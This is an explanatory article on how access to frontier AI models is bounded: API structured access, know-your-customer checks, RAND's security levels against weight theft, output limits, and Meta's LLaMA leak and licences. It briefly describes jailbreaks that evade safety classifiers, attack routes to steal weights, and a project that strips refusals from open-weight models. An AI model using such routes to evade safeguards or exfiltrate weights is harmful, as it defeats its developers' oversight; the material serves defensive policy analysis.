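# Technical and Social Enforcement of Access to Frontier AI Models

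## What bounds access to a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies and governments try to decide who may have a copy of a model, who may only send it requests, how much of its ability each user gets, and which countries it may be accessed from. A model's access perimeter is the boundary between those who may hold or use it and those who may not, together with whatever enforces that boundary. Software enforces part of it, and contracts, laws and the judgement of particular people enforce the rest. These controls do not always work well together. For example, when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company shut out every customer, according to Anthropic's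 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The word "frontier" has no settled meaning. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that can serve many different tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The amount of computation is a rough proxy for capability. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that a state department must review the definition every year and recommend changes, so California's legislators seem to have expected the threshold to become outdated.

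### Holding a model and calling it

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Most customers of the frontier companies never get the weights. Instead, their software uses an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers and to receive its answers.

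Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, based a proposal for releasing AI safely on this difference. He points out that weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which can write an essay when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building they don't own. He calls this structured access, a controlled interaction between user and system set up through "technical and often bureaucratic means". It has to prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the model or building their own version.

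Shevlane argues that information about a dual-use technology usually has no harmless part that could be published on its own. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers released the model openly but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they could use the model in full.

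The larger difference is in how much control the developer keeps after granting access. A developer who has given away a model's weights cannot take them back, and the recipient can pass them on. An API provider can require a login, monitor use, cut off a user who breaks the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane describes an intermediate option in which the weights work only with a secret key, which the developer can store on trusted hardware, though he considers it difficult to protect software on other people's computers. Withdrawing API access stops only future use. The user keeps the answers already received and can try to train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

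Developers give up these controls when they release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of such models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Keeping the model on a server also lets the provider serve different people on different terms. An access tier is a level of service with its own eligibility rules and safeguards. For example, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. A deployment region is a country or group of countries where the provider offers the service. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them.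 Shevlane already described a text generator paired with a second model that filters its output. Classifiers make mistakes, and users look for wordings that get past them, called jailbreaks. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model immune to all jailbreaks.

### Technical and social enforcement

Enforcement is technical when a machine blocks an action regardless of what anyone has agreed or decided in that case. A server that receives an invalid key returns an error, even if the sender has paid the bill and signed the contract. Enforcement is social when it relies on people or institutions to promise, vet, judge, report or punish. If a customer breaks a promise not to share a key, nothing happens until somebody notices and decides to act.

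Four things mainly limit access to a frontier AI model: technical controls, contracts, law and institutional practice. Technical controls include keys, encryption, classifiers and limits on the number of requests. Contracts bind only customers who have agreed to their terms. Laws apply whether or not a person has agreed to them, and breaking them can lead to fines or prison. Institutional practice is the least clearly defined of the four, and includes a company's vetting of applicants, a university's supervision of its researchers, and a profession's habits about what to share and with whom.

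The comparison of software with law comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) argues that four forces constrain what a person does: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, by which he means the way the physical world is built. Online, software and hardware, which he calls code, take the place of architecture. In one of his examples, a legislature trying to stop the theft of car radios could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car so that it stops working when removed. Either measure might stop the thefts, but they would impose very different burdens. A government worried about stolen model weights has a similar choice between harsher penalties and encryption that makes the stolen file useless to the thief.

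The constraints also differ in when they act. Law and, to a large extent, norms threaten a later penalty, whereas architecture acts at the moment of the attempt. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) gives the example of a brick wall, which blocks people immediately rather than punishing them later. Law can also work through the other three constraints. A statute can require a manufacturer to fit seatbelts that fasten themselves. A government can likewise require an AI company to install a particular control, so a boundary that looks purely technical may exist because of a legal order.

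Lessig's four forces only partly overlap with the four means above. Contract has no separate place in his scheme because he treats contract law as part of what makes a market possible. Price restricts access to an expensive model, but it does so by ability to pay, which few people who set access perimeters have in mind. *Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) begins its criticism of the theory with the market.

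Software restricts access differently from a physical barrier. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a law-review note, treats it as a distinct form of regulation that is rule-bound, possibly opaque, impossible to ignore, and liable to fail suddenly. All four traits fit a safeguard classifier. A security researcher with a legitimate reason for her question cannot argue with the classifier and may never learn which word triggered it. Once someone finds a bypass that works broadly, it may work for everyone who hears of it. Social enforcement is slower and easier to sway, but a person reviewing an application can make an exception or ask a follow-up question.

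Code is also a weak constraint when users control it. Lessig (1999) argues in *The Limits in Open Code* that open-source software undermines a government's ability to regulate behaviour by regulating code. The argument applies fairly directly to open-weight models. An order to add a classifier can bind a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it has very little effect on someone who has the weights and can leave the classifier out.

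### Social facts and machine signals

The rules that set an access perimeter mostly sort people by social facts, such as nationality, company ownership, employer, and intended use of the model. A server receives only signals, such as a key, an IP address (the number that tells the network where to send data), payment card details, or a scanned document. Every perimeter of this kind therefore depends on how well somebody connects those signals to the social facts.

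Lessig worked through an early version of the problem, in which Pennsylvania forbids children in the state to look at pornography online. To enforce the rule, someone has to know whether the user is a child, whether they are in Pennsylvania, and what they are looking at. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, even one who tries to look older, but the internet of the 1990s provided none of the three facts. Lessig concluded more generally that "what you can't know determines what you can control". Even the IP address was poor evidence, because Lessig found no necessary link between an address and a person, and many addresses changed from one session to the next.

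Ownership is even harder to check. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a company's "affiliate" as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A lawyer with access to company registers could reasonably apply this definition, but no field in an API request shows whether a customer meets it.

The gap is partly a design choice. In the mid-1990s, anyone at the University of Chicago could plug a machine into the network and use the internet anonymously, while Harvard Law School admitted only registered machines and traced what each one did. Administrators chose both arrangements. An AI provider can likewise ask for more identification, but its users would lose some privacy and it would lose some customers.

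It would be asking for a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Lessig defines a person's identity as everything that is true of that person, and authentication as whatever raises confidence in one claimed fact. A credential is a standard device for authentication, such as a passport for citizenship. In his example, a bank customer wants to empty an account. The teller compares the name with the record, asks for two forms of identification, looks at the signature, and finally asks the manager, who knows the woman. Each step raises the teller's confidence without reaching certainty, and the teller stops when confidence is high enough for the sum at stake.

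An AI provider is in a worse position than the teller because the customer keeps sending requests after the first transaction. The identity check shows who opened the account, but not who is sending later requests. National Law Review warns companies that requests may come from internal tools and autonomous agents with a model built into them, so the employee whose nationality matters may never log in to the provider.

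### A laboratory applies for a restricted tier

In a hypothetical case, a computer-security lab at a university outside the United States wants access to a tier with fewer restrictions on questions about software flaws.

1. A doctoral student opens an ordinary account. The server compares her IP address and the country of her payment card with a list of supported countries, and lets her in. (Technical, though people drew up the list.)
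2. The head of the laboratory fills in a form about its staff, its funders and its purpose. (Social: these are claims, and nobody has yet authenticated them.)
3. The provider runs a know-your-customer check. A program compares names with sanctions lists. An employee reads the university's registration, telephones the department, and tries to work out whether a corporate sponsor controls the laboratory. (Mostly social: the program produces matches, and the employee decides what they mean.)
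4. The employee approves the application, and the university signs a contract that forbids sharing and limits the research to software the laboratory has permission to test. (Social.)
5. An engineer changes a setting. The server now accepts the laboratory's key for the restricted tier, and a classifier with a shorter list of forbidden subjects screens the requests. (Technical.)
6. A researcher leaves for a company that would never have qualified, and takes the key along. The server receives a valid key and answers. (Neither kind of enforcement acts.)
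7. Monitoring software flags requests from unfamiliar addresses. An analyst looks at them, writes to the laboratory, and does not believe the reply. (A technical signal, then a social judgement.)
8. The provider cancels the key. (The decision is social. The refusal that follows is technical, and immediate.)

No component has malfunctioned at the sixth step. The server was built to check a key, and for some months the key was good evidence that a request came from a vetted laboratory, but then it stopped being so. If the provider had sent the laboratory the weights, the last step would not exist.

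### What can happen to a perimeter

People can evade a perimeter by presenting the right signal when the social fact it is supposed to indicate isn't true, as the departing researcher did. Software helps them as well as hindering them, and Lessig counts circumvention tools as code too.

They can contest it in court or in public. Shevlane considers the complaint that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that open release lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. His reply seems right, but it answers the complaint only where somebody outside the company actually has a say.

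A perimeter can also become moot without being breached, because the same capability is available elsewhere. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report that argues for releasing weights in stages, puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at only a few months. If that holds for the capability in question, a perimeter does little more than delay access, though the delay may still be worth having if defenders use it.

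Finally, whoever has authority over the rule can change it. A provider can rewrite its terms of service, and a government can issue an order or lift one.

Five questions bring out how a particular perimeter works:

- What does the rule sort people by? "Located in a country" and "owned from a country" can pick out very different customers.
- What can the machine see? The further the available signals lie from the fact in the rule, the more depends on whoever connects them.
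- Who decides? In the invented case it was one employee of the provider, with a telephone.
- How does anyone notice a breach? An API leaves records, if someone reads them. A copied file may leave none.
- Who can change the rule? The customer usually cannot, and sometimes the provider cannot either.

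## Guarding model weights against theft

Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can revoke that copy the way a provider can cancel a customer's key. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, gives a reported training cost of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but might be able to infer it from the weights. Meta already lost control of its LLaMA weights when they leaked in 2023.

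RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Weights fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Most people who use a model also never need to read its weights.

RAND graded defences against the theft of model weights into five security levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), into requirements for buildings, chips, networks and staff. This first revision covers only what a company has to plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips. It is meant to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

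### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched for records of real attacks. They listed an attack if they found evidence that somebody had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. They sorted the resulting 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, into nine groups.

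Four of the groups are what most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising someone's credentials, undermining the access-control system, and going around it, for example by finding a less protected copy. One group is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are access to hard-to-reach data or networks (such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Physical access ranges from a planted USB device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for 180 dollars, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

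Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. For example, encryption doesn't protect model weights if someone extorts an employee who has permission to decrypt them.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes rate the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same intelligence agency can run routine operations at OC4 and top-priority ones at OC5. For each attack and each class, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND then placed each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals could reasonably ignore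 those eight, which would leave it exposed to states that use them.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Access controls, basic encryption, multifactor login | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests | – |
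| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, the company's own staff (OC3) | Few central copies, narrow interfaces, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Output limits in hardware, encryption in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

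An independent layer is one the security team believes would hold even if every other layer failed. The numbers rise because RAND expects strong attackers to have many zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" attackers at its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attackers at its level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being. The levels also assume that any state attacker is foreign and works in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were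 willing to use state power against it.

### How the main controls work

**Central storage.** At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, though researchers may still copy them from one server to another. At SL3 the weights are kept in a few centrally managed locations, and staff cannot make more copies. Each copy to a new data centre needs approval from several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people make copies, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on the weights under an output limit. Interviewees disagreed sharply over such limits. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought so small a group was unnecessary or unworkable.

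**Encryption in use.** Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. A sealed-off part of the processor generates the key, never releases it, and runs only code that has been audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. Under the standard, an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, first shuts the host computer out of its memory, then decrypts the weights, and encrypts the results before it lets the host back in. Even an administrator with full control of the host can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this is valuable, although the 2024 versions for graphics chips did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. The standard leaves open whether suitable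 accelerators will be on sale in time.

A narrow interface, through which customers send text and get text back, gives a thief few ways to extract the weights. Researchers need broader access. In RAND's example, a function returns one weight by its position in the file. Each call is harmless, but an engineer can repeat it until they have copied the whole model. SL3 therefore calls for the security team to certify each function as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, one function could run the model forwards and another could pass corrections back, without either returning a weight. The standard also places models inside Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network where only tested and signed code can run, and forbids interactive programming there.

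The standard suggests splitting a cryptographic secret between two employees so that neither can act alone on the weights. At least one must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee. The machine can check that two valid approvals have arrived, but not whether the second person read the request or whether both signed under pressure. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and submission of any change to the code around the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change in one night.

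### What a limit on outgoing data buys

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief using the full capacity of a connection that carries 4 megabytes (MB) per second, roughly the text output of a large service, would need about 5.8 days to copy it. At 0.1 MB per second, the same copy would take about 231 days.

RAND warns that security plans should account for thefts smaller than the full file. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight instead of the 16 in this example, so a thief can take a file a quarter of the size. Many models also consist of specialised parts, only some of which are used for any one request, so stealing just a portion of the weights might already be dangerous.

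| What the thief takes | At 4 MB per second | At 0.1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 2 bytes (2 TB) | 5.8 days | 231 days |
| All weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | 1.4 days | 58 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights (125 GB) | 8.7 hours | 14 days |

This is why RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the real one.

However, a thief on a busy connection has to share it with customers. Taking all 4 MB per second would cut them all off, and someone would soon complain. A thief who kept to 1 per cent of the traffic to avoid notice would need about 579 days to copy the full file. The limit therefore also protects the weights by making fast theft conspicuous, provided that somebody is watching.

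The limits RAND proposes are far lower than either speed in the table. At SL4, it suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected area each year to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights, enforced by hardware such as low-capacity cables. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second. The large service in the example sends out about 126 TB a year, 63 times the model's size. It would have to cut its output more than a thousandfold or spread it over a great many separately limited sites. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about this control. Some called it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different workplaces in mind, since a research group can probably live with such a limit much more easily than a public chatbot can.

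For a completely isolated network at SL5, RAND gives a fixed limit of 50 GB a month across all forms of communication, with several people reviewing anything that leaves. Under the limit alone, someone could extract the full example model in 40 months and the 4-bit version in ten. A fixed limit protects large models better than small ones, and RAND concedes that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

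The *SL5 Standard* calls its hardware limit a hard cap that holds even if every detector fails, but it doesn't specify a number and assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs to send. It recommends saving capacity by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It also forbids the network that holds the models from having external connections or publicly accessible components. On its face, this would prevent a company from offering those models over a public API.

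A limit makes theft take longer, which helps only if someone notices before the copy is complete or the model loses its value by then. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, although many experts doubt that such traps work. It also suggests running test software inside the protected area that keeps trying to get data out, which can reveal a gap before an attacker finds it. But RAND also reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, much longer than 231 days. The model's loss of value may therefore offer more protection than detection does. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, as the Centre for Future Generations estimated, a thief who waits 231 days receives a model that is no longer far ahead of what anyone can download.

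### How much of the standard a machine enforces

The standard takes 43 controls, in ten families, from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST and adds guidance for AI companies to each control. In the count below, a control goes in the machine column if, once it is in place, a device or physical barrier blocks the unwanted act without anyone judging the particular case. All others go in the column for people and suppliers, including those that require a company to buy, inspect or test a machine. A control that mixes the two is classified by whatever blocks the act at the moment of the attempt.

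| Family | Controls | Machine or barrier | People or suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Configuration management | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Programme management | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Personnel security | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | 1 | 8 |
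| System and communications protection | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| System and information integrity | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 23 | 20 |

Machines or barriers enforce 23 controls, and people or suppliers uphold 20. Another reader could easily reverse the result to 20 and 23 by moving three controls from the first group to the second: approval by two people, the ban on wireless equipment, and the rule that encryption devices must come from two different manufacturers. The count also gives a limit on outgoing data the same weight as a list of suppliers. It therefore supports only the rough conclusion that machines or barriers enforce about half of the controls.

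Of the 20, thirteen concern suppliers, covering what their contracts must require, how to test and inspect their products, and whom they employ. Four concern the company's own staff, and two are procedures for reviewing and analysing suspicious data. The remaining one is the escort rule, under which only custodians may enter the protected rooms unescorted and two authorised people must be present at all times.

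Many of the 23 machine controls also depend on those suppliers. An accelerator accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, and the firmware runs the memory isolation and the encryption. According to the standard, someone who alters the chip during manufacturing can bypass every other mechanism. Two more controls rely on software that screens incoming data for malicious content, and by the standard's own account, the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

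Each staff job gets one of five sensitivity levels based on its access, from ordinary corporate access to custodian of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. However, a private company can consult only lawfully available private sources, and the standard describes such vetting as "inherently limited" and suggests that companies may need government help. It does not yet specify how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much employee monitoring the laws of California and Illinois allow.

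### When the thief works there

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. One of RAND's examples, from outside AI, is a woman who stole trade secrets from the telecommunications company Motorola before boarding a plane to China. A court sentenced her to four years in prison in 2012.

The sentence may have deterred other people, but it could not make the information secret again. Prosecution also requires that someone notice the theft and that a court can reach the thief. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That supports training staff to report such behaviour, but the figure covers only thieves who were caught and does not show how often colleagues would have reported equally odd behaviour by honest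 employees.

### What companies have in place

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 developers and identifies model weight security as a shared component. The developers wrote these policies themselves and can change them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to capability through AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's requirement that a model needing the ASL-3 Security Standard be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Apart from the state programmes, this list is close to RAND's description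 of OC3. It excludes states that develop new attacks specifically against Anthropic. The policy anticipates that a higher standard, which protects against theft by states, will become necessary, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) records that Anthropic's 2023 practices required more than one person to authorise access to the systems on which it develops and runs frontier models. They also required the company to track the chain of custody in its supply chain. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether such measures are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic only 10 per cent for setting quantitative thresholds for containment, because its policy gives a vague estimate of the resources to spend on security and no figure that the measures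 must meet.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in a security newsletter, estimates that frontier AI companies are broadly at SL3, which matches the level Anthropic describes. This is an outside judgement, not an audit, and "broadly" may cover large differences between companies. If it is right, the companies can expect to stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but not a state making a serious effort.

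Nobody credible seems to claim to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of it, and expects that, on the present path, companies will automate AI research before they reach it. The institute's task force includes staff from AI companies, chip makers and data-centre operators, as well as security specialists. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said the goal was to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years, which roughly fits the standard's date of 2028 or 2029. RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort.

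Even a company that adopted the standard would largely be assessing its own compliance. Its chief security officer or site security manager certifies the protected rooms, and the standard lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Knowledge that does not sit in a file

A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the techniques and design know-how that made them good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a RAND study, applies the same method to this know-how. Such know-how compounds. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who learns the methods can therefore train a comparable model with less hardware.

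The study identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. These levels build on those for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods. A company may still choose different levels for its weights and insights. In the study's example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 because it expects thieves to target the weights.

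Most of the controls described so far work because weights are large and kept in a known place, but an insight can be very small and is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives. A method that fits on a page of text takes up only a few kilobytes, which can be sent in a fraction of a second under a limit of 0.1 MB per second. An insight can also leak through a conversation, a glimpsed screen or a conference presentation, so an amateur may not need any special skill to obtain it. The people whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

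The study's main safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know the whole of a method and it is kept in fewer places. Computers can enforce some of this by blocking access to a document. They can't stop someone who has read it from talking about it, so the rest depends on discretion, training and restrictions on what people do. At the top two levels, those restrictions extend to researchers' travel and communication.

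### The cost to research

RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Researchers learn by trying things quickly, and strict security slows each attempt with reviews or access restrictions. Much of the popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its user full access to the weights and so would not meet even SL3's requirements. At SL4, the security team can veto commercially important product decisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these conflicts to be greater for insights, because protecting them affects ordinary conversation as well as particular servers.

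The standard keeps the strict area small by requiring only work that needs direct access to the weights to happen inside a Weight Enclave. In the wider protected network, both researchers and AI models can write and run experimental code that hasn't gone through full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. A powerful model inside the enclave could also send out a short plan for less capable models to carry out, which would use little of the enclave's outgoing capacity.

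This is a good reply for work that doesn't require the weights. It is weaker for interpretability and some kinds of training, where researchers need the access to weights that the enclave restricts. Training across several sites is especially difficult because the standard forbids network connections between enclaves in different buildings and requires staff to carry large data transfers on encrypted physical media. The standard lists distributed training as an open question, along with whether the checks on signed code are feasible for the normal work of training, running and studying a model.

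To answer the objection, the Institute for Security and Technology's task force also wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within three to six months of deciding to, rather than work under it from now on. That postpones most of the daily inconvenience, but a company still has to pay for the buildings and chips years before it knows whether it will need them.

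## LLaMA's leak and licences on downloadable weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each. About a week later anyone could download the weights. Meta was already sending out the files, so nobody needed to break into its servers to get them.

### How the weights got out

Meta wanted to give LLaMA to more people than the few researchers with ties to large AI companies, but not to everyone. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes its criteria, which covered academic researchers; people affiliated with government, civil society or academia; and industrial research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), and agreed to a noncommercial licence. Meta then decided case by case.

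The criteria therefore sorted people by employer and purpose, but the form recorded only what applicants claimed about each. It is unclear how closely Meta checked those claims. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Josh Hawley's Senate office, its vetting appears to have been minimal. Better vetting might not have helped much, because each approved applicant received a complete copy and only the applicant's promise then kept it private.

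On 2 or 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link that lets people download a file from one another's computers without a central host. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the post to Friday 3 March, while Tech Newsday dates the first one to Thursday 2 March. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta could hardly miss a leak this public, but it might never have found out if a recipient had quietly passed the files to one friend or one intelligence agency.

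Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy anyway.

Copies soon appeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets copyright owners get material removed quickly by notifying the website, without waiting for a court. In a notice published by GitHub and dated 21 March, Meta (2023) claimed exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository named llama-dl. Ten days later GitHub received a *DMCA Counter Notification* (2023), which denied that the repository infringed. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to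 court. Meta therefore had until about the middle of April to sue or see the repository return, and it is unclear which happened.

Meta's takedown requests removed some copies from the internet, but not the torrent's copies, which were on its users' own machines. The requests may have had more effect on institutions that cared about their reputations. Stanford University, which had built a model called Alpaca on top of LLaMA, withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The Stanford case fits that description, since the people who still respected the licence were mostly those Meta had least reason to worry about.

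In June two US senators, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than five months after the first LLaMA. This time it largely stopped choosing recipients one at a time and let people download the weights under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

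### What a licence can do once the weights are public

A licence permits something that the rights holder could otherwise forbid, and for software the power to forbid usually comes from copyright. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, a problem the analyst firm RedMonk discussed in September 2026, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If copyright does not apply, a developer has to rely on contract, and someone who took the file from a torrent may never have agreed to one. In either case, the licence is only a text that accompanies the weights and does not stop the model from running for someone who violates it.

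Three restrictions in Meta's later licences show how much depends on who could find out.

**Very large companies.** Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a company needs separate permission from Meta if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Later Llama licences repeat the limit. Few companies are that big, and Meta knows which ones they are. One of them could still run the model secretly on its own servers, but every employee who knew would have to keep quiet, and the company would risk a lawsuit. Only Meta could sue, but it can afford to and, as a rival, has a commercial reason to. This is probably the easiest of the three restrictions to enforce, though it has little to do with safety.

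Meta does not license the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union (EU) or companies whose principal place of business is there. People in the EU may still use products that others build with these models. A download site can refuse European IP addresses, but an IP address is poor evidence of where a person is domiciled or a company has its headquarters. Once a company has downloaded a model, people outside the company may not know it is there. Meta could act on a breach if it heard of one, but a European regulator would have little reason to help, because the restriction seems designed to limit Meta's exposure to EU law rather than to protect anyone in the EU.

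Meta's acceptable use policy bans, among other things, violence, weapons development, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. These rules depend on the user's purpose, which is hard for Meta to observe because a model on someone else's hardware sends it no record of what people ask. Meta therefore relies on others to report violations by email. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes. The evidence was a paper the researchers had published themselves. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no access key to revoke, and a Californian judgment would probably have had little effect on a Chinese military institute.

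Meta has apparently enforced its rights in at least one later case. In May 2026 the Heretic project, whose software strips the refusals out of open-weight models, announced that it had received a legal notice from a firm representing Meta and had removed all its Llama derivatives, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project's own account, first posted on Reddit, describes the notice only in general terms. If it's accurate, the threat worked quickly against a project with a public name and public repositories, but people who had already downloaded the modified models still have them.

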